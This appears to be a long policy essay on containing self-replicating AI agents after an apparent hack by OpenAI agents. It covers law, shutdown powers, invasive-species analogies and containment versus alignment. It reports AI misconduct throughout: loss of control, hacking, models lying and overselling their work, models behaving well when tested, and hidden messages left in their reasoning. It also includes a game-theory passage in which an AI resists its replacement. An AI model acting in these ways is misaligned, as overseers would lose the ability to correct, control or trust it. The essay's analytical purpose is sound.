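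California defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. No one was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that it had lost control of a model but had nothing to report. Even if an agent copied its own weights to another country, the company might not have to tell the state.

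These duties also depend on the developer knowing what its agents have done. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident has little effect if the company isn't looking for incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

### Liability and the case against OpenAI

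On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and developing dangerous models without necessary safeguards. He claims that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law, and he is also suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Both laws are general and existed long before AI agents.

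The complaint cites far more incidents than the public knew about. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, NPR reports. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

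The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and doesn't mean that its agents carried out 80 cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Another incident in the complaint is access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

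The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a court order requiring it to change its practices, either of which could matter far more.

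On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

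Florida's earlier suit concerns harm from chatbots, but two of its ten counts could matter for agents because they treat ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). Under strict product liability, a victim has to show that a defect caused the harm but usually doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. This would help a victim who cannot find out what precautions a developer took.

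Senator Hawley also wants the law to treat agents as products. His bill with Senator Murphy would apply the federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable as agents' abilities change.

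Illinois already holds users of AI responsible in one area, hiring. Since January 2026, an employer there can be liable if its use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect, even if another company built the system. A self-sovereign agent has no user to hold responsible. Its victims could sue its developer, or perhaps take money from the agent's own accounts, but it would have no owner who might restrain it to avoid a lawsuit.

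### Powers to order a shutdown

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission strong influence over companies that want European customers. But the AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model.

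Members of the US Congress have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use those shutdown methods in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties if the company did not comply. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the bill as under consideration in mid-September.

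A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, covers the organisations where agents work (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Under the bill, NIST would write standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (IANS, 2026). A hospital that followed these standards would know which agents it had and who had built them, so it could cut one off without waiting for a federal order.

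Speed is the main difficulty with emergency orders. If officials need a day to gather evidence and agree on an order, an agent that can copy itself in an hour may have already moved to other machines by the time they issue it. Officials will also hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on. They could save time by deciding in advance which signs require an immediate shutdown, such as an agent starting copies on machines its owner doesn't control, and by allowing companies to act first and explain later. They could also begin by stopping one account or group of agents, so that the model's other customers can keep using it.

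### Cooperation across borders

An American shutdown order has no force in a foreign data centre unless the foreign government agrees to enforce it. The nearest existing model is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, whose members run 24-hour contact points to help one another preserve evidence and find suspects. Russia and China have not joined. A government that suspects another of using an agent for spying may also be reluctant to reveal how it traced the agent.

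Police have sometimes shut down programs on hijacked machines in many countries. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers. They used the network to send an update that removed the program that April, without visiting each owner, but Emotet was back by November.

A population of agents could be harder to remove this way if its members made their own decisions and had no central servers for police to seize. The authorities would need a weakness they could exploit in each copy, such as a shared flaw or an account it depended on. Governments would also have to agree on whether they could alter software on the computers of one another's citizens.

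Some cooperation could work without a new treaty. A cloud company that operates in 30 countries can close an agent's accounts in all of them under its own terms of service. A payment network can refuse to transfer money to a provider that ignores warnings about hijacked or self-copying agents. These measures would reach many data centres that American police could not, but they would not reach those that are paid in cryptocurrency or protected by a hostile government.

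### Open weights and the defenders who use them

Fewer of these measures work on privately run open-weight agents than on any other kind. No developer monitors these agents, so developers have nothing to report. Their owners can remove a label or an expiry date. If the European Commission had a model withdrawn, copies that people had already downloaded would keep working.

Identifiers are also difficult to implement for AI systems that users run themselves, and Chan and colleagues had no worked-out method for this in 2024. They suggested following the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues security certificates to websites. This would help honest owners obtain identifiers, but it would not make anyone else use them.

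Such agents are easier to restrict when they try to multiply. One processor in a shed can run only so many copies, so an agent that wants more must have its owner buy hardware, or rent or hijack some itself. It would face customer checks if it rented servers, and would leave traces on other people's machines if it hijacked them. It would also need an identifier to deal with any bank or employer that required one. Institutions could therefore limit the spread of these agents even if they never found the original.

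A government could ban developers from publishing the weights of future models that can copy themselves or hack. The ban would not affect weights that are already public or developers in other countries. Ball argues that self-sovereign agents will arrive with or without such a ban, and that people might want more open models to defend themselves.

A small hospital could use an open model to look for flaws in its own software without sending patient records to another company. It could also train the model to analyse attacks that a commercial model might refuse to discuss. If only a few companies supplied models for defence, an outage or a mistaken account closure could leave many organisations unprotected at once.

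How much an open model helps defenders depends on how quickly they repair the flaws they find with it. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with the same flaw, and a new open model lets both attackers and defenders find it on the day of its release. If 900 organisations repair it that day, but the other 100, such as small clinics with too few staff, take a month to install the update, attackers have 100 targets for that month.

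Developers could give defenders a head start by letting security teams use a model for a month before publishing its weights. All 1,000 organisations would then have time to repair that flaw before attackers could use the model to find it. The developer would have to keep the weights from leaking during that month, and the delay would not protect anyone from flaws the security teams missed.

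## The case for acting fast

Those who call for rapid containment want people to start soon and to respond quickly once an agent gets loose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) cites both his warning and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems but not at levels that could lead to a loss of control.

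Experts may still disagree at the end of Amodei's year. The case for acting before they agree depends on how much harder delay makes containment, which ecologists have studied for invasive species.

### How people manage invasive species

Governments first try to keep harmful species out, for example by inspecting cargo. If a few individuals arrive anyway, people try to find and kill them all. If that fails, they try to confine the species to one area, and if it spreads further, they pay every year to limit the damage. According to *Invasive Insect Species*, economic studies generally find that prevention and containment are more cost-effective than dealing with the damage later.

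One reason to act fast is that the area an invasive species occupies can grow by more each year. A patch of weeds that spreads 10 metres a year in every direction covers about 314 square metres after one year and 100 times as much after ten. Searching is also expensive, because the last few individuals are the hardest to catch. *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species* gives this as the reason an attempt to remove mongooses from the Japanese island of Amami-Oshima failed.

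Most introduced species never become a problem. The tens rule, a rule of thumb from the 1990s, holds that about 10% of the species introduced to a new region establish themselves there and about 10% of those become pests, which makes ten pests for every 1,000 introductions. Later studies found much higher rates for some groups, including birds and mammals. *Invasive alien species*, by the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, counts more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide. More than 3,500 of them, or about 9%, have documented harmful effects, which is close to the 10% in the tens rule.

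Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents. If most escaped agents also died out or did little harm, a few escapes without serious damage would be weak evidence that the next one would be safe. In that case, strict checks on every agent would also mostly delay harmless ones.

### The same alga in two seas

*Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical alga sold for aquariums, shows how much timing can matter. In 1984 it covered about a square metre of seabed off Monaco, and nobody removed it. By 2000 it had spread along the coasts of six Mediterranean countries. Large meadows of it greatly reduced the diversity of native species, and fish that fed on it became unfit to eat (UC Riverside Center for Invasive Species Research, "*Caulerpa taxifolia*").

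On 12 June 2000 divers surveying seagrass near San Diego noticed the alga in a lagoon. Genetic tests later matched it to the Mediterranean plants. Weed scientist Lars Anderson reports in *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* that treatment began 17 days after the discovery. Divers covered the plants with plastic sheets and put chlorine underneath. The work succeeded at this lagoon and a second site. It took six years and cost about $7 million, according to California Sea Grant.

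Some scientists had wanted to study the alga in the lagoon first, and some doubted that anyone could eradicate it. The team tested several chemicals in small containers before treatment, but it didn't wait to learn how the alga would grow in California. The California Water Boards believe waiting for the water to be officially listed as impaired would probably have let the alga spread and raised the cost.

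The quick response relied on earlier preparation. The federal government had listed the alga as a noxious weed in 1999 because of the damage in the Mediterranean. A regional water official treated the invasion like an oil spill, which released $100,000 in emergency money almost immediately.

*Effect of Climate Change on Introduced and Native Agricultural Invasive Insect Pests* lists five conditions for a successful eradication and warns that most attempts to eradicate insects will fail. California met all five in its campaign against the alga, but AI agents that copy themselves would be harder to eradicate.

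| Condition | The alga in California | Agents that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|
| People detect it early | Divers already working in the lagoon recognised it | OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own tests |
| An available method works on it | Chlorine under plastic sheets killed it | Closing an account stops an agent on a rented server, but not one on a hijacked server |
| The money lasts until the job is done | Agencies and a local power company kept paying | Companies protect their own systems, but may not pay to clean up other people's |
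| Managers have authority and public support | Officials issued permits and negotiated with boat users | A government's authority ends at its borders |
| It does not come back | California banned possession and sale of the alga | Anyone who has the weights can release the agent again |

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because someone could release the same agent again a week after a successful clean-up. California's success was also incomplete in this respect. San Diego Reader's *Freeze it kill it and throw it away* describes a later fight against another *Caulerpa* species in San Diego Bay.

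Acting fast can also backfire. In 1997, California officials poisoned Lake Davis to get rid of northern pike, a predatory fish, before they had won local support. Anderson reports that lawsuits followed, settlements came to more than $9 million, and pike were still in the lake years later.

Waiting is sometimes cheaper than responding immediately. *Integrating Spread Dynamics and Economics of Timber Production* simulated the spread of Chinese tallow, an invasive tree, through forests in the southern United States. Total costs were lowest if control began once the tree had invaded 5% of the area. Before that point, searching for the trees cost more than it saved. But tallow spreads slowly enough for a forester to wait, and AI agents might spread too fast for that.

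### Ten agents that double every 21 days

Suppose ten agents each earn enough to pay for one copy every 21 days, the doubling time in the earlier example of an agent's budget. After *t* days their number is:

N(t) = 10 × 2^(t/21)

There are about 27 agents after 30 days and about 4,000 after six months. The number grows tenfold every 70 days.

Suppose a response team can remove 100 agents in each 21-day period. If there are 90 agents when it starts, they double to 180 and the team reduces them to 80, then 60, then 20, and then none. If there are 110, the number grows to 120 after the first period, then 140, 180 and 260. The team therefore succeeds only if it starts before about day 70.

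This growth depends on several assumptions, and each of them could fail.

- **The copies work.** Every new agent has to be able to make another, and many attempts failed even in Palisade's tests on poorly defended servers.
- **The surplus pays for copies.** A forum post, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, assumes that an agent with more money than it needs will replicate. It might just as well save the money, or its owner might take it.
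- **Earnings hold up.** As in the earlier example, competition between copies could push pay down.
- **Compute stays available at the same price.** If agents need scarce processors, their own demand could raise the rent.
- **Nobody removes any agents.** Even a slow response lengthens the doubling time.

Ecologists usually expect growth to level off. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* uses a logistic curve, on which a population and its damage grow quickly at first and then approach a ceiling. If there were only enough work for 1,000 agents, ten agents on this curve would grow to about 26 after 30 days and about 800 after six months.

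After the first month, observers would see 26 or 27 agents and could not tell whether the population would grow to 800 or 4,000. Either way, it would exceed the response team's limit of 100 within about three months.

### Selection for resistance

Removing some agents can make the rest harder to remove. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues compare partial control of agents to the widespread use of antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria. Gavi's *AI alone won't solve problem antibiotic resistance* notes that resistance to most new antibiotics appears within a few years of their introduction.

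Suppose ten of 1,000 agents have a trait that makes them immune to the method people use to remove agents, and each sweep removes 95% of the rest.

| | Agents the method can remove | Agents it cannot remove | Share it cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After one sweep | about 50 | 10 | 17% |
| After two sweeps | about 2 | 10 | 80% |

The two sweeps were still worth doing, because they reduced the population from 1,000 to about 12. But if people stopped there and the survivors doubled every 21 days, the population would be back at 1,000 after about 19 weeks, and about 800 of those agents would have the protective trait. The first sweep removed about 940 agents, but repeating it then would remove only about 190.

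This assumes that copies inherit the protection. If the ten agents survived only because their servers were in a country that ignored requests to shut them down, a copy that moved elsewhere would be as easy to remove as any other agent. But if they survived by using a program that hides their activity, every copy could bring it along.

Agents might also adapt without selection. Unlike a bacterium, an agent could learn why other copies had disappeared and change its behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents almost never give up an ability once they have it, because nothing selects for less capable versions. This is too strong if agents have to cover their own running costs. Cave fish lost their eyes because sight was useless in the dark, and an agent that spends money on hiding when nobody is looking for it will grow more slowly than one that doesn't.

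Using two methods at once can prevent much of this. If 1% of agents can survive each method and the two traits are unrelated, only one agent in 10,000 can survive both. A population of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such agent. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together for the same reason. The advantage of combining methods is greatest while the population is small.

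Partial control can work. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated, without reaching everyone. It succeeded because each infected person passed the virus to fewer than one other on average, and no strain could evade the vaccine. Containment of AI agents would likewise have to stop every variant, including the most resistant, from copying itself as fast as it is removed.

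### The comparison with malware

Boudry predicts a long contest without catastrophe, based on the record of computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, and some viruses rewrite their own code, but defenders have caught up long before every computer was infected.

He allows one exception, a rogue AI that starts with a slight advantage in attack and improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. He considers this very implausible. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs still behave much like pets because breeders shaped their ancestors. By the same reasoning, the commenter suggests, escaped agents might keep much of their training.

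An arms race can do a lot of damage without ending in catastrophe. The US government estimated that the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage. The toll is larger for antibiotics, Boudry's other example of a contest that neither side wins. AI Impacts' *Alexander Fleming antibiotic resistance and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk* (2023) reports that resistant infections contribute to more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States alone.

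In the past, malware and the defenses against it also developed largely at human speed. When defenders blocked a virus, a programmer usually had to write a new one. An agent could work out what had gone wrong and try something else within minutes.

Defenders can use AI too. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) points out that banks already use automated systems to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds, and proposes defensive agents that would watch other agents and respond just as fast. But a hospital that has to test a repair before installing it will take longer to fix a flaw than to detect it. Boudry's comparison is therefore more convincing for well-defended systems than for neglected ones.

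The history of malware is a poor argument for waiting, because defenders acted early. The US government set up its first computer emergency response team within weeks of the Morris worm in 1988, long before malware became an industry.

### The precautionary principle

Müller and colleagues invoke the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, which covers only "cost-effective measures". In their reply to Boudry, they go further and write that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

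Cost-benefit analysis and planning for the worst outcome can give different answers. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. It saves $10 billion on average, so it is cost-effective at $1 billion but not at $50 billion. Someone planning for the worst outcome would favour it at either price.

Müller and colleagues could reply that nobody knows the real probability and that no sum of money makes up for the collapse of society. This is a good reason to spend more than a simple average suggests. But it doesn't help much in choosing between two options that both have a terrible worst case. A ban on advanced agents might prevent an escape or leave defenders without the tools to stop agents that someone built anyway.

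An even stricter version comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. In *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, David Kyler wants to apply it to AI. If Krueger is right that current tests can show danger but not safety, no developer of advanced agents could meet this burden, so the rule would amount to a ban.

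Early restrictions can prevent an escape, but they also postpone whatever good the agents would have done, such as finding security flaws before criminals do. When an attack happens, people rarely notice that a delayed product would have prevented it.

Lawmakers may also write rules for the wrong danger. In 1865 Britain required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of steam-powered road vehicles, and Parliament still required someone to walk ahead of light cars until 1896. A rule for agents could become just as outdated if it covered only models above a certain size and small models then learned to copy themselves.

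Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and when it ended two years later, a new law had made several of the powers permanent. Hasty orders can also have wider effects than intended. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, describes a US directive that required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. The order covered even the company's foreign employees and in effect disabled the models for every customer.

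Finally, expensive rules favour companies that are already large. A safety review that cost $5 million would hardly matter to OpenAI, but it could keep a start-up with $10 million out of the market. Customers would have fewer developers to choose from, and a flaw in one developer's model would affect more customers. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by basing fees on company size or by applying the most expensive requirements only to the most capable models.

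### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described why technology is hard to control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Weed managers face the Collingridge dilemma. According to *The cost of doing nothing about a sleeper weed*, they need to be confident that a plant will do harm before they commit money to removing it. But they rarely detect a fast-spreading plant while removal is still possible.

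It is also hard to prove that early action worked. *The value of looking ahead*, a paper on the mountain pine beetle, finds that managers may see no immediate benefit from planning ahead, even when it slows the beetle's spread in the long run. Similarly, if a limit on copying prevents harm, critics can say the harm would not have happened anyway.

Scientific American argues that people have the most influence over AI at the beginning. It compares the present to the Cambrian explosion more than 500 million years ago, when the animals that happened to survive founded most of the major groups alive today. But an observer in the Cambrian could not have told which animals those would be, and people may be just as bad at telling which AI designs will matter.

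Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later. For agents, this often favours restraint, because too much restraint is easier to undo than too little. A developer that holds back a model's weights for three months can still publish them, but it cannot recall them once they are published.

### What people can do early

A measure makes sense before the danger is certain if people can reverse it and it would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

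| Measure | What it would do | What is lost if the danger is small | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of agent variants, and logs that agents can't edit | Help people find every copy of a faulty agent | Storage and staff time | Stop keeping them |
| Shutdown drills | Show whether a company can stop its agents | Some interrupted work | Stop holding them |
| An emergency team with its own budget | Begin removal within days, as in California | Salaries and equipment | Disband it |
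| A delay of a few months before a developer releases the weights of models that can copy themselves | Give defenders time to make repairs | Some later research and products | Release the weights |
| A temporary ban on agents that rent servers and copy themselves without permission | Keep the first self-funding agents from multiplying legally | A few experimental businesses | Let it expire |

Rana and Singh propose most of the records and shutdown tests, along with the ban on unsupervised copying. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists monitoring, incident response and infrastructure for agents among its research priorities, so some of this work could start as research before any law requires it.

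The ban is the most restrictive of the five measures, but even Boudry, who thinks the danger is overstated, supports banning self-replicating agents. Delay is also likely to hurt the ban's chances more than those of the other measures. Few lawful businesses now depend on agents that copy themselves without permission, but if thousands did, their owners and customers would oppose the ban.

Supervising every computer that can run a capable model would be hard to justify, because it would be enormously expensive and would create a surveillance system that governments might not give up. A permanent licensing system is easier to justify once people know which agents are dangerous. Until then, lawmakers could let each restriction expire after two years unless they vote to renew it, and base that vote on the logs and incident reports from that period.

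## Containment compared with alignment, limits on development and coexistence

The argument's fourth premise is that nobody can make agents' goals reliable in time. People who doubt this can put alignment first. Those who accept it can try to contain agents, limit the development of new ones, or offer agents terms that would make peace better for both sides.

### Containment first

Suleyman argued on X on 7 January 2026 that people cannot steer what they cannot control, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He thinks alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

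Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A developer has full control of a model's weights during training and can shape its goals then. An agent that later escaped might keep those goals, but the developer could no longer correct them if they were bad.

Even someone who considers alignment the more important problem has a reason to want containment while researchers are still making mistakes in aligning agents. Suppose a company rewards an agent for reducing the number of open customer complaints, and the agent starts deleting complaints. If the agent is contained, the company can restore the complaints from a backup and retrain the model, but if copies are already running on other people's servers, it can fix only the next version.

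Containment can also start soon. OpenAI's September overhaul of its training environment, for example, took 11 days. But the barriers have to keep working for as long as dangerous agents exist. If the barriers have a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure is about 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence constantly and forever, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says he has met no one with a reassuring answer to how they could do this.

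He therefore wants companies to build systems for particular fields, with limited autonomy. Microsoft's medical system, for example, correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors managed about 20% at best. Such a system needs a patient's test results and a way to show its answer, but not a bank account or permission to rent servers, so it would be much easier to contain than an agent that could do any office job.

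Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, so his plan needs cooperation between companies and governments. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes how, without it, some companies and governments might keep control of their own AIs but be unable to protect people from the pollution and wars that uncontrolled AIs cause.

### Alignment first

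The case for putting alignment first is that containment weakens as agents become more capable. People design barriers against the attacks they can think of, and a more capable agent can think of others. A well-aligned agent would not look for a way out, and would report any it found by accident. On this view, barriers eventually fail, and the outcome then depends on the agents' goals.

Alignment, unlike a spending cap, also stays with an agent that moves to another server, because the copy keeps whatever goals are in its weights. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) focuses on the technical side of alignment, though Carlsmith considers other parts of it crucial too.

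In a podcast interview with Tom Reed recorded on 29 June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, said that the leading companies' alignment plans all involve training good character into their models, using AI systems to help supervise more capable ones, and watching closely for deception. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

He worries most about what happens when models become better than the people who supervise them. People can still usually tell when a model's work is bad and correct it. After that point, models will increasingly produce the feedback that trains their successors. All the evidence for today's methods comes from before this change, so it may not apply afterwards.

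Irving saw a small example of this problem around 2022, while working on Sparrow, a chatbot at DeepMind. The developers had trained it to answer factual questions, and it had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism when it answered questions, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

The developers of Sparrow could notice the problem and change the training, but developers may not always get that chance. They can try again after a failed experiment to make a model more capable, because the result is only a weak model. If they fail to align a very capable agent, it may do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain it.

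Irving has disagreed with Dario Amodei about this since they worked together at OpenAI. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't want to rely on it.

Both can cite evidence from 2026. In Anthropic's Siren tests, the newest models misused what they found outside their sandboxes far less often than an earlier model did.

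Anthropic has also used Claude as an automated alignment researcher, which could speed up progress. Irving thinks mathematical research on alignment may suit automation especially well, because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. Research is harder to automate when people cannot easily check the results. For example, an agent could produce a training method that makes models look honest in tests without making them honest, and producing such methods faster would not help.

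The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, has collected evidence on the other side. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write malware that spreads by itself. That model is from 2025, but MIRI also cites a 2026 observation by Greenblatt that current models regularly oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't. Other researchers found that models sometimes recognise a test and behave well to pass it.

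Suleyman raised a related problem in a September interview with CNBC, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He said OpenAI had discovered that models had altered their own written reasoning to leave messages for later versions of themselves, and that nobody knew why. Developers read this reasoning to find out what a model is planning, so tampering with it weakens both alignment research and monitoring.

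The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's alignment methods had therefore failed to produce a reliable model, but its tests caught the failure before release. Such tests would reveal less about a model that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested.

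Together, this evidence shows that nobody can yet prove they have made agents' goals reliable. That is a weaker premise than the original one, that nobody can make them reliable in time, but it is enough to justify some containment without first concluding that the agents are untrustworthy.

The time alignment researchers have is also uncertain. Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years, but says it could take 10 or 20. The blog post *Lines of Defense for Transformative AI* (Fae Initiative, 2026) mentions a November report in which researchers with some access to AI companies warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves. It also cites contrary research, including tests in which agents struggled with open-ended AI research.

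As Ball points out, even if one company fully succeeded in aligning its agents, those of companies that did not adopt its methods might not be aligned. Criminals could also retrain an aligned model whose weights are public. Aligned agents might help people defend themselves against these other agents, but only if there were enough of them and they were at least roughly as capable.

### Limits on development first

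Krueger wants governments to stop the development of advanced AI before it produces agents that no one can align or contain. The essay from Imagining the Digital Future similarly argues that if people can survive, it will probably be through an international agreement to restrict smarter-than-human AI until alignment catches up.

Limits on development have an important advantage over the other approaches because they can prevent dangerous agents from existing at all, whoever would have built them. They also apply to chip factories and data centres, which are relatively easy to find. An agent can copy itself within an hour, but an advanced chip factory takes years to build, and a large data centre uses enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

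A treaty could require countries to declare their large data centres, admit inspectors and keep training runs below an agreed amount of compute. That limit would have to fall as training methods improved. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay within the original limit and train a model that would once have required eight times as much. To keep capability from rising, the treaty would have to halve its limit every year, and it would eventually apply to machines that universities and small companies own.

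The nearest precedent for an AI treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people expected then, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, and a single hidden project might be enough to make it fail if the project's agents could copy themselves.

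Irving distinguishes three levels of government action:

- Any government can strengthen its own defences, for example against cyberattacks, without waiting for others.
- Governments can arrange a pause of at least a few months before a particularly dangerous training run.
- Several countries can agree on a longer slowdown.

During a short pause, companies could move staff and compute from making models more capable to making them safer. They could also use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, which a company in a race would find hard to justify. Irving thinks governments should attempt all three levels and should have started already.

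He expects the economy to keep growing during a pause, since people have barely learned to use the models they already have. He admits that a pause would delay newer models, which would do more and probably cost less.

Irving also thinks coordination is less hopeless than it looks. Agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly heads of AI companies and a few political leaders, might slow development considerably. A small group is easier to bring together, but each member has more power to wreck the agreement. If each of ten people has an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35%.

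In September 2026, some of those people supported a slower pace of AI development. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" argued that AI was advancing faster than safety measures, and called for independent evaluations, coordination between leading companies and international cooperation. Financial Express reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

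In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", about 1,300 employees of AI companies, including senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help them slow AI progress. The request makes sense if each company fears that slowing down alone would only let its rivals get ahead.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. An auditor could discover that a company was ignoring its own safety rules, but the accord doesn't limit how fast the company may train more capable models.

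The delays since then have been the companies' own decisions. Anthropic, for example, postponed its next training run by six weeks, which may be long enough to repair known security flaws but is very little time to work on the questions about alignment that Irving raises.

Limits on future training also do nothing about existing agents. If today's open models can already copy themselves to poorly protected servers, even a perfectly enforced treaty would not remove that danger. But it would slow the agents' improvement, which would give defenders time to secure those servers.

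### Coexistence and why each side might attack

Joseph suggested offering agents legal personhood in return for good conduct. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop a version of this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights without being considered conscious.

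Their argument concerns AIs of moderate power, which might win a conflict with people but could also lose. People can switch off a weak AI, and an extremely powerful one could ignore whatever people offered it.

At present such an AI would be its owner's property. Suppose its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, and the owner could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner would have a strong reason to replace it, and the AI would have a reason to resist, because it could not pursue its goals after being deleted or retrained. Police and governments would side with the owner, so the AI would have a reason to disempower anyone who might help the owner, perhaps all of humanity.

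Salib and Goldstein describe the choice with this matrix. "Attack" means permanently preventing the other side from pursuing its goals, and "ignore" means leaving it alone. The numbers are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 for each side | People get 5,000, AIs get 0 |
| **People ignore AIs** | People get 0, AIs get 5,000 | 3,000 for each side |

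If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore people, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for people either way, and the same reasoning applies to the AIs. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

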